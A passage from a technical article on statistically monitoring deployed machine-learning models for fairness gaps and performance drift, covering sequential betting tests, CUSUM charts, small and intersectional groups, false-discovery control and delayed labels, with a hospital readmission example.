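Chugg and colleagues compared their test with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap would arise by chance alone. One version tested each new batch of data at the full significance level. The other halved the level with every batch, which keeps the total false-alarm probability within the limit.

The researchers measured equal opportunity on three datasets. On credit data, a random forest's outputs for people who defaulted differed by 0.034 between those with and without a university education. On US census data, another random forest predicted who had public health insurance, and the groups were people with and without eyesight problems. On synthetic health-insurance data, a logistic regression gave men an average risk of 0.235 and women 0.174. For the credit and census data, the researchers made a fair model for comparison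 by adding the gap to the scores of the lower-scoring group, and averaged the results over 300 runs.

The uncorrected permutation tests gave far too many false alarms. They beat the betting test in only a few cases, and in those they gave false alarms more than half the time. The corrected tests were slower than the betting test. When the census model was fair for 400 steps and then became unfair, even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded a 10% false-alarm rate, while the betting test stayed within its limit. On the insurance data, Chugg and colleagues sampled people unevenly by region, in one case taking 70% from the south-west. This slowed the betting test, but it still beat corrected permutation tests that had evenly sampled data.

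This is good evidence against repeating a fixed-sample test, with or without a crude correction. It is weaker evidence for this betting test, because the corrected fixed-sample test was easy to beat. Its correction halves the significance level with each batch, which leaves 0.005% for the tenth batch if the total is 5%. A correction that reduced the level more slowly would have done better. Chugg and colleagues also deliberately left out other sequential tests.

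### From a test to a change detector

The betting test checks whether a gap has existed at any time since the start. It is slow to detect a later change, as any single bettor who starts on launch day would be, and its stake also adjusts more slowly as the sum in the stake's denominator grows. After 2,700 fair pairs, roughly a year's worth for the small group, a ten-point gap would take about 1,200 pairs to detect. The paper's main result gives a delay that doesn't depend on the length of the fair period, but its proof allows the delay to be as long as that period.

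Starting a new copy of the test at every bet turns it into an e-detector. If all the copies share one stake, the team can use the same recursion as before, with this payoff as the multiplier and the ARL counted in bets. The team can set the stake from the last few hundred pairs, because the guarantee only requires the stake to be fixed before the next result arrives.

For the small group, a limit of 5,475 gives an ARL of at least two years. A detector that tests only whether this group is worse off would find a ten-point gap after about 27 days of outcomes. The e-detector for the group's own miss rate took 22 days, but it relied on a baseline miss rate of at most 20%. With a five-point tolerance, the gap detector would need about 11 weeks.

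### Monitors that estimate the gap

The bettor's money measures the evidence for a gap but not its size. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that output an interval for the gap after every decision. They treat the model as a black box and update in under a millisecond. With a pointwise guarantee, the interval contains the true gap with probability 1 − δ at any one time. A team that watches continuously needs the uniform guarantee, under which the intervals form a confidence sequence.

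The simplest case, which Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe, is a single rate that never changes. After n observations, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

√(log(2/δ) / (2n)) for the pointwise guarantee, or

√(1.1 × (2 × log(π × log(n)/√6) + log(2/δ)) / n) for the uniform one.

For a gap, the monitor gives each group half of δ and adds the two margins together. With δ at 5%, the small group's gap has these margins:

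| Outcomes | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| One month | ±12 points | ±25 points |
| One year | ±3.5 points | ±7.4 points |

If the hospital raised an alarm when the uniform interval excluded zero, it would typically need about 200 days of outcomes to detect a ten-point gap present from the start. The betting test needed about 17 days with a good stake. The intervals are wide because they use only the range of the outcomes and because adding the two groups' margins allows for the worst error in both groups at once. After an alarm, they still help the investigator judge how large the gap might be.

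Results that depend on earlier ones need stronger assumptions. Henzinger and colleagues model the system as a Markov chain. If the monitor observes the chain's full state, it can estimate the transition probabilities directly. If part of the state is hidden, they assume that the chain has settled into its long-run behaviour and that the team knows an upper limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the chain. The margin for a simple rate is then 3 × √(mixing time) times the pointwise margin for independent data. With a mixing time of 10 decisions, the monitor needs 90 times as much data for the same precision.

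Ignoring the dependence is worse. Cano and colleagues give the example of a system that alternates between a coin with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance, but rarely switches. In the long run, half the results are heads. A monitor that assumed a single coin would report a large bias with high confidence, because most of its data would come from one of the two coins.

All these intervals describe a long-run average, so they respond slowly to recent changes. Cano and colleagues also describe a monitor for a changing rate, but using it requires knowing how much each outcome changes the rate.

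### Stream-based tools

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, take a more practical approach, using a monitoring language called RTLola. Their monitor groups events by person, treats different people as independent, and estimates each group's rate as

(cases with the result + p × κ) / (all cases + κ).

Here p is a prior guess at the rate, and κ is the number of imaginary cases the guess counts as. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated gap exceeds a fixed limit. The imaginary cases prevent many early false alarms, but the estimates have no error bounds and the limit has no stated ARL.

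In a simulated hiring process, Baumeister and colleagues used a prior of 50% with the weight of 24 cases and a limit of ten points. The monitor raised no alarms when men and women each had a 50% chance of a job. When women's chance was 20%, it raised alarms constantly from about step 85. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing κ and the limit by simulation, and tried this on university seminars with 100 applicants each. With κ at 80 and a limit of ten points, random allocation of places caused 187 times as many alarms as a method that equalised acceptance rates. With κ at 30, it caused about six times as many. But random allocation ignores gender, so the alarms it causes are false if the monitor is meant to detect discrimination. A team would do better to simulate a fair process and set the limit for a chosen ARL.

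They also replayed COMPAS screenings from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS predicts whether defendants will reoffend, so a false positive can be confirmed only after two years without a new offence. Once those outcomes began to arrive, the monitor detected the gap between Black and White defendants' false-positive rates in less than a month.

In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) turn this approach into a tool with live plots. It can estimate a rate from the full history or a recent window, and users can define a fairness metric with a short formula. Their COMPAS specification for true-positive rates shrank from 30 lines to 13.

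FairMon also tracked the share of Google Play Store content moderation that was automated in December 2025. The share stayed above 90% for Italian and English, but for German it often fell below 80% and then approached 100% at weekends. A chart of the gap between German and English would therefore need a baseline that allows for the day of the week, or it could raise an alarm every week.

### A CUSUM of the gap in 48 simulated runs

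Few experiments have tracked a fairness gap with a control chart. In the master's thesis *Towards Fair ML*, Kruyt (2023) compared five methods on 13 kinds of synthetic bias and found CUSUM and two sequential tests particularly effective. Roy and colleagues used CUSUM in the KAISEN experiment, where a stricter alarm limit increased both the average run length (ARL) and the number of missed changes.

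Their chart tracked the equalized-odds gap between commercially insured patients and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The 48 runs covered 16 diseases with three random seeds each. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients, and the first eight windows served as the baseline. Starting at window 20, the simulation increasingly suppressed correct positive predictions for the Medicaid and uninsured group. The alarm limit was a multiple of the baseline standard deviation, with a minimum of 0.15.

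| Limit, in standard deviations | Changes detected, out of 48 | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | ARL, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 11 | 3 | 52 |

The ARL here is the number of windows without a change, 576, divided by the number of false alarms. Because it pools all 48 runs, it describes almost none of them individually. At the middle limit, 43 runs had no false alarms in their 12 monitored windows before the change, while the other five had a false alarm about every two windows.

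The errors depended on the simulated cohort much more than on the disease. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Those seven changes went undetected at every limit. The cohorts with the missed changes had noisier baselines, so the rule gave them higher limits, which averaged 0.33, compared with 0.29 for the third seed. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one cohort does not transfer to another.

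That conclusion rests on three seeds. The 16 runs that share a seed may also share random numbers, so they are probably not independent. But all the cohorts came from the same simulator, which suggests that chance differences in the baseline can cause the problem without any real difference between populations.

The chart's settings made it very sensitive to such differences. Its allowance was 0.005, which suits detecting a gap that widens by one percentage point. The gap's standard deviation between windows was about 0.05, so an average over eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018. If the baseline estimate is too low by that much, the running total climbs by 0.013 per window even when the model hasn't changed, and reaches the average middle limit of 0.31 after about 24 windows. An estimate that is too high delays detection.

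This probably explains much of the pattern, because the cohorts with the false alarms had the lowest and most variable baseline estimates. The team would need about 100 baseline windows, or 120,000 patients, to reduce the standard error to the size of the allowance. If the team only needs to catch a ten-point widening, it can instead raise the allowance to 0.05, and a baseline error of 0.018 then matters much less.

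## Small groups and many groups at once

A hospital that monitors fairness usually has more than two groups to compare. It may want charts by age, ethnicity, insurance and clinic, and many of these groups will have few patients. Every extra chart adds false alarms, but the bigger problem is usually that evidence accumulates slowly in small groups.

### Rarity costs more than sharing the budget

The small group in the running example has only 7.5 readmitted patients a day. With an ARL of two years, its chart therefore takes 19 days of outcomes, or 142 readmitted patients, to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%.

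Suppose the hospital divides all its patients into 20 groups of this size and still wants only one false alarm in two years across all 20 charts. Each chart then needs an ARL of 40 years, or 109,500 readmitted patients. This raises its alarm limit from 35 points to 56 and the delay to 247 patients, or 33 days. (The formula log(ARL)/I overstates both delays. It gives 306 patients, or 41 days, for a group with its own budget and 412 patients, or 55 days, for one of 20. The difference is two weeks either way.)

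The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes, in days of outcomes.

| Share of all patients | Readmitted patients a day | One chart with the whole budget | One of 20 charts sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 19 | 33 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 62 | 128 |

A chart for a group with 5% of the patients takes twelve times as long to detect a change as a chart for the whole hospital. Sharing the false-alarm budget among 20 charts multiplies the group's delay by only 1.7, because the number of patients needed grows with the logarithm of the ARL. With sharing, every group needs about 100 more readmitted patients, whatever its size. Collecting them takes less than a day for the whole hospital but more than two months for a group with 1% of the patients, so a team should still avoid charts it doesn't need.

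Large changes are much easier to detect. The small group's own chart, with a limit of 35, detects a rise to 40% after about 56 patients, or seven and a half days.

### Charts for low counts

Many control charts treat counts as normally distributed, which fails when the counts are small. The small group has seven or eight readmitted patients a day, so the model misses 1.5 of them on average. The usual three-sigma limit is just below five misses. A normally distributed count would exceed that limit about once in 741 days, but the exact binomial calculation gives a false alarm every 133 days. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never detect an improvement. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* lists the same problems for manufacturing processes with very few defects.

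An exact limit corrects the false-alarm rate but not the delay in detection. If the alarm requires six misses in a day, false alarms come every 3.4 years, and the limit can't be adjusted more finely because misses are whole numbers. The chart then takes about 133 days to detect a rise in the miss rate to 30%. For a very rare error, a three-sigma limit doesn't make sense. If an error affects 0.1% of the group's 50 daily discharges, the limit is 0.7 errors a day, so every error raises an alarm.

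A Bernoulli CUSUM is the better choice, as it updates after every case instead of waiting for a daily count. For example, the hospital's chart, which adds 3 points for a miss and subtracts 1 otherwise, needs 19 days, compared with 133 for the exact daily chart. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that the Bernoulli CUSUM is substantially faster than a Shewhart chart of grouped data and better than a CUSUM of grouped data. Because its total moves in steps, it can't match every target ARL. A limit of 34 points gives the small group an ARL of 636 days, and a limit of 35 gives 735. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) chooses the limit with the lowest ARL above the target.

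Another option is a g-chart, which plots the number of cases between events. Each gap is plotted as soon as it ends, so there is no need to wait for the end of the month. In a year of anaesthesia records with 97.5% compliance, *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* found trends on a g-chart that a conventional chart of the same data did not show. But one short gap is weak evidence unless events are very rare. In the small group, one miss in five is followed immediately by another even when nothing has changed.

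A geometric CUSUM accumulates the evidence from successive gaps, and Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that it is equivalent to the Bernoulli CUSUM. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* gives settings for 18 baseline rates between 0.1% and 4%, so a team monitoring a rare error may not need to calculate its own. In *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008) compared the Bernoulli CUSUM with the Sets method, which looks for a run of short gaps. The CUSUM detected changes faster in all but a few of the cases they tried.

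### The smallest detectable gap

A small group can also make a fairness audit look reassuring when the audit had little chance of finding anything. In the KAISEN experiments, Roy and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that one test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the number of positive cases in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate of 30%. The table gives some of their results, averaged over 16 simulated diseases, with gaps in percentage points.

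| Comparison | Positives in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Largest measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 15 | 3 |
| Insurance | 39 | 29 | 51 |
| Age | 30 | 33 | 11 |
| Race | 9 | 60 | 27 |
| Race and insurance | 3 | 102 | 70 |
| Income and race | under 1 | 298 | 64 |

A gap can't exceed 100 points, so by this formula no gap could have been detected for two of the three intersections, the two with the largest measured gaps. Age carries the opposite risk, that a real gap goes unnoticed. The age gap was not significant for any disease, but the test could not reliably have found a gap of less than 33 points. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every result, which takes no extra effort and would prevent many false reassurances.

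The formula is a normal approximation and assumes that both groups are as small as the smallest one. With three positives in each group, it correctly shows that no difference is detectable. Even if the model missed all three in one group and none in the other, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 10%. If the small group were instead compared with a large group whose miss rate is known to be 20%, three misses out of three would have a probability of only 0.8% at that same rate. A total failure would therefore be detectable, but a rise to 50% would usually go unnoticed. No method can estimate the miss rate of a group with no positives.

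(The paper's general table of sample sizes is less useful, because its columns disagree. For 8,000 patients per group, it gives a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap but a smallest detectable gap of 1.6 points.)

In the running example, one month of outcomes can reveal a gap as small as about 7.5 points between the small group and everyone else. An intersection with 5% of the small group's patients has about 11 readmissions a month, and its smallest detectable gap is 33 points. With a full year of data, that gap is still about 10 points.

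### Splitting the budget or controlling false discoveries

You can split the false-alarm budget between charts without assuming anything about how the groups are related, because expected numbers of false alarms add up even when the groups are correlated. This works well when a change affects one or two groups. If many groups change together, it leaves some of the evidence unused because it doesn't combine data across charts.

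The false-discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the groups that a monitor declares changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that a monitor with a finite ARL cannot guarantee a low false-discovery rate. If nothing changes and the team waits for the first alarm, every group declared at that moment is a false discovery, so the rate is 100%. They instead limit the false-discovery rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A team that plans to monitor for twice as long must halve this limit to keep the same error rate.

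Their procedure, e-d-BH, runs an e-detector for each of K groups and sorts the totals from largest to smallest. It declares the top r groups changed, where r is the largest number for which the r-th total is at least

K / (α × r).

Suppose the hospital has 20 groups that each contribute one readmitted patient per step, and it sets α at 1/5,475 for an ARL of two years. If only one group changes, its evidence must reach 109,500, the same threshold as if the hospital had split α evenly across the groups. If five groups have strong evidence, each needs to reach only 21,900, which takes about 57 fewer patients per group, or about a week less. The procedure therefore makes a small group that changes alone neither harder nor easier to detect than an even split would.

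Real changes in some groups also make it easier to declare a change in an unchanged group by mistake. When four groups have truly changed, the guaranteed average time to the first false declaration drops from two years to 146 days. The groups don't have to be independent, but each group's evidence must remain valid given the results from all the others.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested this on 100 simulated streams over 400 steps. The means of either 10 or 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation at step 101. The delay in the table is the number of observations until the method had flagged 80% of the changed streams.

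| Method | Chance of any alarm with no change | Delay, 10 changed | Delay, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no adjustment for their number | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Split budget | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

SHEREF comes from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), which also covers streams that join or leave, as when a clinic opens or closes. SHEREF's guarantee applies to reports at times fixed in advance, so it suits a monthly report better than an alarm that can come at any time. Another method in the comparison was designed to keep the false-discovery rate at 5% at any fixed time, but its rate was 91% when the team reported at the first alarm and nothing had changed.

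### Combining the groups into one alarm

Sometimes it is enough to know that at least one group has changed, without knowing which. The simplest combined statistic is the maximum of the groups' CUSUMs, which triggers an alarm when any group's CUSUM reaches a common limit. This is the same as splitting the false-alarm budget among the groups, and it works best when few groups change.

The sum of the groups' CUSUMs works best when many groups change, and it can hide a change in one small group. At baseline, each group's CUSUM averages 6 points, so the sum over 20 groups averages 120 and fluctuates widely. By a rough calculation, an average of two years between false alarms requires a limit of about 230. A rise to 30% in one group adds 1.5 points a day to the sum, so detection takes about two months, compared with 33 days for separate charts. If all 20 groups change, the sum reaches the limit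 in about four days.

Halme and Koivunen review methods between these extremes. A team could run a CUSUM for every possible set of affected groups, but 20 groups have over a million such sets. Mixture methods avoid this by assuming that each group has some chance, often 10%, of being affected. This assumption reduces the noise from unaffected groups. In simulations with 100 streams, these methods were fastest when a single stream changed, and their advantage shrank as more streams were affected.

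When the change affected most streams slightly, a chart based on the James–Stein estimator did better. This estimator pulls the estimated changes in all streams towards a common value, which reduces their total error. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also found that combined alarms usually came sooner than alarms that identified the affected streams. However, after a combined alarm, the investigator still has to find out which group has the problem.

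Hierarchical models apply the same idea to the groups' error rates. Such a model assumes that the groups' true rates vary around a common average, and it estimates each one as

w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the overall rate, where w = n/(n + κ).

Here n is the number of cases in the group. If true miss rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of three percentage points around 20%, κ is about 178. Suppose one group's miss rate rises to 30%. After a month, its estimated miss rate would typically be 25.6% if the group has 5% of the patients, but only 22% if it has 1%. An alarm limit of 25% for all groups would probably detect the rise in the larger group but miss it in the smaller one.

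Pooling gives better estimates on average and can help a team set baselines for groups with little history. But it treats part of an unusual group's difference as noise, which can hide the groups a fairness monitor is meant to detect. A team that pools should set a separate limit for each group size, or use the pooled estimates only after an alarm to judge how large the problem is.

### Searching for the worst group

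The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of patient characteristics, and labelling cases for all of them may be too expensive. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which cases to label, aiming to find the worst-performing subgroup with few labels. This kind of search uses results from some subgroups to estimate performance in others, so it can miss a small subgroup with a problem that similar subgroups don't share.

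Halme and Koivunen describe a simpler approach, in which the team samples one group until its CUSUM reaches the alarm limit or returns to zero, and then moves on to the next. This assumes that the team can get labels from any group on demand.

The worst result in a search across many groups also tends to overstate the problem. If 20 groups of 225 readmitted patients all have a true miss rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will average about 25%. The team should confirm the worst result on new cases before treating it as a fault.

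Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, search much more widely with a tool called DriftInspector. It lists every combination of characteristics that covers at least 1% of the training data, then compares the model's accuracy on each subgroup in a reference window with its accuracy in a recent one. It raises an alarm if the difference for any subgroup exceeds five standard errors. The tool tracked 192,099 overlapping subgroups in the Adult Income data and 26,597 in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

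Each experiment altered part of one randomly chosen subgroup, by flipping labels in the income data or blurring photographs. There were up to 50 such experiments for each subgroup size, and as many without any change. On the income data, DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the changes, averaged over subgroup sizes. DDM, which tracks only overall performance, missed 25.3%, and ADWIN missed 45.4%. DriftInspector's false-alarm rate was 1.6%. On the photographs, it missed 1.8% and raised no false alarms.

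These results are good evidence that overall accuracy can hide a change in a subgroup. They are less informative about very small groups. The tool ignores any subgroup below 1% of the data, and a subgroup just above that size had only about 41 cases in each window of income data. Its accuracy would have to fall from, say, 87% to about 40% to trigger an alarm.

The false-alarm rate also applies to a single comparison of two windows. If a team repeated the comparison on new data every week, a 1.6% rate would mean a false alarm about once a year. Alarms are also likely to come in clusters. In one photograph experiment, the altered subgroup had only the 17th strongest result, and many of the stronger results came from narrower parts of the same subgroup.

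### A mammography monitor

In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) tested a CUSUM on a model that reads mammograms, using 217,672 images from 20,128 people in an Emory University dataset. The model detected 68% of positive images overall, but did worse for women aged 80 or over and for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The latter group had only 67 positive images in the whole dataset, and the difference for this group was not statistically significant.

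Kundu and colleagues charted the model's overall sensitivity (one minus its miss rate) over 200 simulated batches of 1,000 images. From batch 100, they raised one group's share of the images by 30 percentage points. They set the limit at four standard deviations and tuned the allowance by trying values from 0 to 0.1.

| Group with a larger share | False alarms | Delay, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 1 | 1 |
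| Aged 80 or over | 4 | 2 |

The short delays are less impressive because a 30-point increase is enormous for Pacific Islander patients, who supplied under 1% of the original images. Four false alarms in 100 unchanged batches is also too many for most hospitals.

The experiment changed the mix of patients but not the model's accuracy within each group. It shows that a chart of overall sensitivity can react when a poorly served group becomes much larger. If the model got worse for Pacific Islander patients while their share stayed below 1%, the same chart would barely move. Detecting that decline requires a separate chart for that group, and 67 positive images would be very little data for one.

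### When group membership is missing or inferred

A team can't chart a group that its records don't identify. Kundu and colleagues also studied a public dataset of 54,706 mammograms from the Radiological Society of North America, but they couldn't compare racial groups because the dataset has no information on race. In the Emory data, race is unknown for 12,177 images, about seven times the number from Pacific Islander patients.

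If membership is missing at random for a fifth of the small group, the chart gets fewer cases, and its delay rises from 19 days to about 24. Missing data are more dangerous when they are related to the fault. Suppose a new clinic doesn't record ethnicity and its data feed is also broken. The patients harmed would then be absent from every ethnic group's chart. The hospital should therefore chart patients with unknown membership as a separate group and track their share of all patients.

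Some teams infer group membership from names or addresses, which dilutes the change they are looking for. Suppose 30% of the patients whom the hospital assigns to the small group don't belong to it, and their miss rate stays at 20%. When the true group's miss rate rises to 30%, the measured rate rises only to 27%. With the same number of cases and the same limit, the delay rises from 142 readmitted patients to about 250, or 33 days, the same delay as if the hospital had shared its false-alarm budget among 20 groups. If the model's errors are related to errors in the inferred labels, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Teams can check this directly only with a sample of patients who have stated their own membership.

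## Labels that arrive late or never

Records can also lack the true outcome. For the readmission model, the outcome is missing for the first 30 days. Solozobov gives typical label lags of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. The effect on a chart depends on whether the lag is the same for every case, whether it varies with the outcome, and whether some outcomes never arrive.

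### A fixed lag

If every outcome arrives exactly 30 days after discharge, the chart gets the same results in the same order, only 30 days later. The ARL doesn't change, and every detection delay grows by 30 days. For the whole hospital, the delay for a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% goes from 1.6 days to about 32. For one of 20 small groups sharing a false-alarm budget, it goes from 33 days to 63. (The cruder formula log(ARL)/I gives 55 days and 85.)

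The lag also means that for 30 days after a repair, the chart still receives outcomes of patients discharged before it. A second alarm in that period therefore doesn't mean that the repair failed. The team should store the date of each decision with its outcome.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested several label delays on a model that predicts whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They used a simulator fitted to survey data. Over 20 steps of 500 cases, each step representing 1.7 days, they gradually halved the strength of the link between treatment and how much the condition interferes with work. Their monitor raised an alarm when precision, the share of flagged people who had sought treatment, was more than five percentage points below its starting value of 78%.

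| Label lag | First alarm in the simulation | Alarm expected from the lag alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 (day 10) | – |
| One week | Step 10 (day 17) | Step 10 (day 17) |
| One month | None in 20 steps | Step 24 (day 40) |
| One year | None in 20 steps | Step 225 (day 375) |

With a week's lag, the same alarms occur four steps later. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so the monitor could not raise an alarm with a lag of a month or a year. The five-point limit has no stated ARL. By a rough calculation, it is about two standard errors, so about one step in 40 would raise a false alarm when nothing has changed.

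### A lag that depends on the outcome

The hospital learns of a readmission on the day it happens, but it can't be sure that a patient has avoided one until day 30. Every label it receives in the first month after launch is therefore positive.

Suppose the model flags 250 of each day's 1,000 patients, of whom 120 return to hospital, and misses another 30 who return. Its precision is 48%. But in the first month, the only flagged patients with labels are those who were readmitted, so precision looks like 100%. The bias can come back later if the number of patients changes. If readmissions are spread evenly over the 30 days and discharges suddenly halve, the true readmission rate is still 15%, but two weeks later only about 12% of the labels arriving each day are readmissions, because the negative labels still come from the busier period.

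The miss rate is an exception because it counts only readmitted patients. The hospital can chart each readmission when it happens, without waiting for day 30. After a sudden change, the share of arriving readmissions that come from patients scored after the change grows steadily for 30 days. By a rough calculation, the chart would detect the rise to 30% after about 16 days instead of 32, and over 200 fewer patients would be missed.

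This shortcut works only if flagged and missed patients return equally soon. If the sickest patients return first and are the easiest for the model to flag, the miss rate might be 15% among early readmissions and 25% among later ones. A new model's measured miss rate would then rise from 15% to 20% in its first month, even though its true miss rate had not changed.

For other metrics there are three ways to deal with the bias:

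- **Wait for complete cohorts.** The team groups patients by discharge date and charts a day's patients only when all of them have reached day 30. This removes the bias but costs the full 30 days.
- **Weight by the chance that the label has arrived.** By day 12, 40% of readmissions have normally happened. If 48 of a day's 250 flagged patients have returned by then, each counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 readmissions, which gives 120 and the correct precision of 48%. The standard error is about 6 points, compared with 3 for the complete cohort.
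- **Model the lag.** A flagged patient who has not returned by day 12 still has a 36% chance of doing so, given the usual 48% risk. The team counts each of the 202 such patients as 0.36 of a readmission, which again gives 120.

Weighting and the lag model give different estimates once the deployed model gets worse. If precision drops to 42%, about 42 flagged patients will have returned by day 12. Weighting correctly estimates 105 readmissions. The lag model estimates 116, or a precision of 46%, because it fills in missing outcomes using the old risk. Its estimate is less noisy, but it hides part of the drop that the monitor is meant to detect.

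Weighting can't make up for missing negative labels before day 30, because none can arrive until then, so the team has to calculate the negatives by subtraction. Both methods also fail if the lag changes. If half of readmissions start to happen by day 12, the weighted estimate of precision will be 60% when the true figure is still 48%. The team should therefore chart the lag, using complete cohorts. For a busy hospital, I expect waiting to be the better default whenever a 30-day delay is tolerable.

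### Labels that never arrive

Some patients return to a different hospital, so after day 30 their records look the same as those of patients who stayed well, and waiting longer doesn't change that. If this happens to 10% of readmitted patients whether or not the model flagged them, the measured miss rate is still right. If it happens to 20% of the missed patients and 10% of the flagged ones, a true miss rate of 20% is measured as 18%.

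A constant bias of this kind becomes part of the baseline and does little harm to a chart of changes. But if a competing hospital opens nearby, the bias changes, and the chart may raise a false alarm or hide a real fault. The team can check by following up a random sample of patients by phone or through insurance claims. (A model's decisions can also prevent an outcome or keep it hidden, which is a separate problem.)

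### What to monitor in the meantime

Inputs, scores and selection rates are available immediately, but a shift in them may be harmless, as the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes.

The selection rate can be very useful for detecting some faults. If the readmission model misses 15 more patients a day because it flags fewer people, the number flagged falls from 250 to 235. A CUSUM of the selection rate with an ARL of two years would detect this in about eight days, long before the first complete cohort. But if the model misses those patients because it flags 15 of the wrong people in their place, the selection rate stays at 25% and the CUSUM would not detect the fault.

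A team can also estimate performance from the scores. If the scores are calibrated, a patient with a score of 0.04 counts as 0.04 of an expected readmission. Suppose the 250 flagged patients have an average score of 0.48 and the other 750 have an average of 0.04. The expected number of readmissions is then 120 among the flagged patients and 30 among the rest, so the estimated miss rate is 30/150, or 20%. If more borderline patients arrive and the unflagged patients' average score rises to 0.05, the estimate correctly rises to 24%.

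This is confidence-based performance estimation, and it fails when calibration changes. Suppose the true risk falls to 42% for the flagged patients and rises to 6% for the others, while their scores stay the same. There are now 105 readmissions among the flagged patients and 45 among the rest, so the true miss rate is 30%. The estimate is still 20% because it is calculated from the scores. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists calibrated scores and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes as the method's main assumptions, and reports less accurate estimates on other datasets where that relation had changed. Recalibrating the scores would fix the estimate, but that requires the labels that haven't arrived.

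### Why inputs can't reveal every harmful change

The example also shows why no other label-free method can solve the problem completely. The patients, their scores and the model's flags are the same before and after the change. Any drift statistic calculated from them therefore has the same distribution as before, and its chart raises alarms just as often. With an ARL of two years, the first alarm after the fault would take two years on average, and would come only by chance. Solozobov gives this argument in general form. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a team without labels can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only if the inputs change too.

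In Lafrance and colleagues' simulation, precision fell from 78% to about 70% while the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. Three types of input monitor gave no reliable alarm. One of them, which tracked the largest shift among 22 features against a fixed limit, raised an alarm at 14 of 21 steps, but all 14 alarms were due to chance.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested proxies on 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The proxies tracked the features, the scores and the model's uncertainty over five 30-day windows. The combined proxy score moved in all five windows when Solozobov added noise to three features, whether or not he also changed the labels, but in none when he changed only the labels. The proxies never use labels, so the second result was certain in advance and illustrates the argument without adding evidence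 for it.

The 5-out-of-5 result is also weaker than it looks. Solozobov counted a detection when the score differed from its value for the same window without the added noise, a comparison that nobody can make in a deployed system. In the first window, the feature-drift indicator had already reached its worst possible value, although the noise had not lowered the model's F1 score. That score, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, was 0.18 with and without the noise.

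In the credit study, Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and monitored 1.37 million loans up to 2018. Natural changes alone set off two of the four proxies in 2009, and all four from 2012. After that, the combined alarm score was at its maximum every year, so it could not rise when something new changed. A more recent reference period would help, though updating it too often would hide a slow decline. At first, the scores were a better guide than the features. In 2009, the PSI was 0.51 for the features, twice the study's limit, but only 0.014 for the scores.

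### Predicting the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by training a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. The second model can be inaccurate as long as it gives higher values to most of the cases with large errors.

The team uses labelled baseline data to set two thresholds. A case counts as high-error if its true error is above the first, and is "selected" if its predicted error is above the second. The method searches a grid of threshold pairs, keeps those for which at most, say, 20% of selected cases have low true errors, and picks the pair that selects the most high-error cases. After launch, it uses a confidence sequence to track the share of cases that are selected.

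The false-alarm guarantee rests on one assumption, that cases which are selected but have low errors don't become more common after launch. The share of high-error cases must then be at least

share selected now − share wrongly selected at baseline.

The monitor uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test to compare this quantity with the baseline share of high errors. If the assumption holds, the probability of a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

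This can make the method insensitive. Suppose 20% of baseline cases have high errors, and the second model selects 60% of them, plus low-error cases that make up 3% of all cases. If the 60% and 3% stay the same, the share of high-error cases has to pass 33% before an alarm is likely, even with no tolerance and unlimited data. If the second model selects 90% of high-error cases, the share only has to pass 22%.

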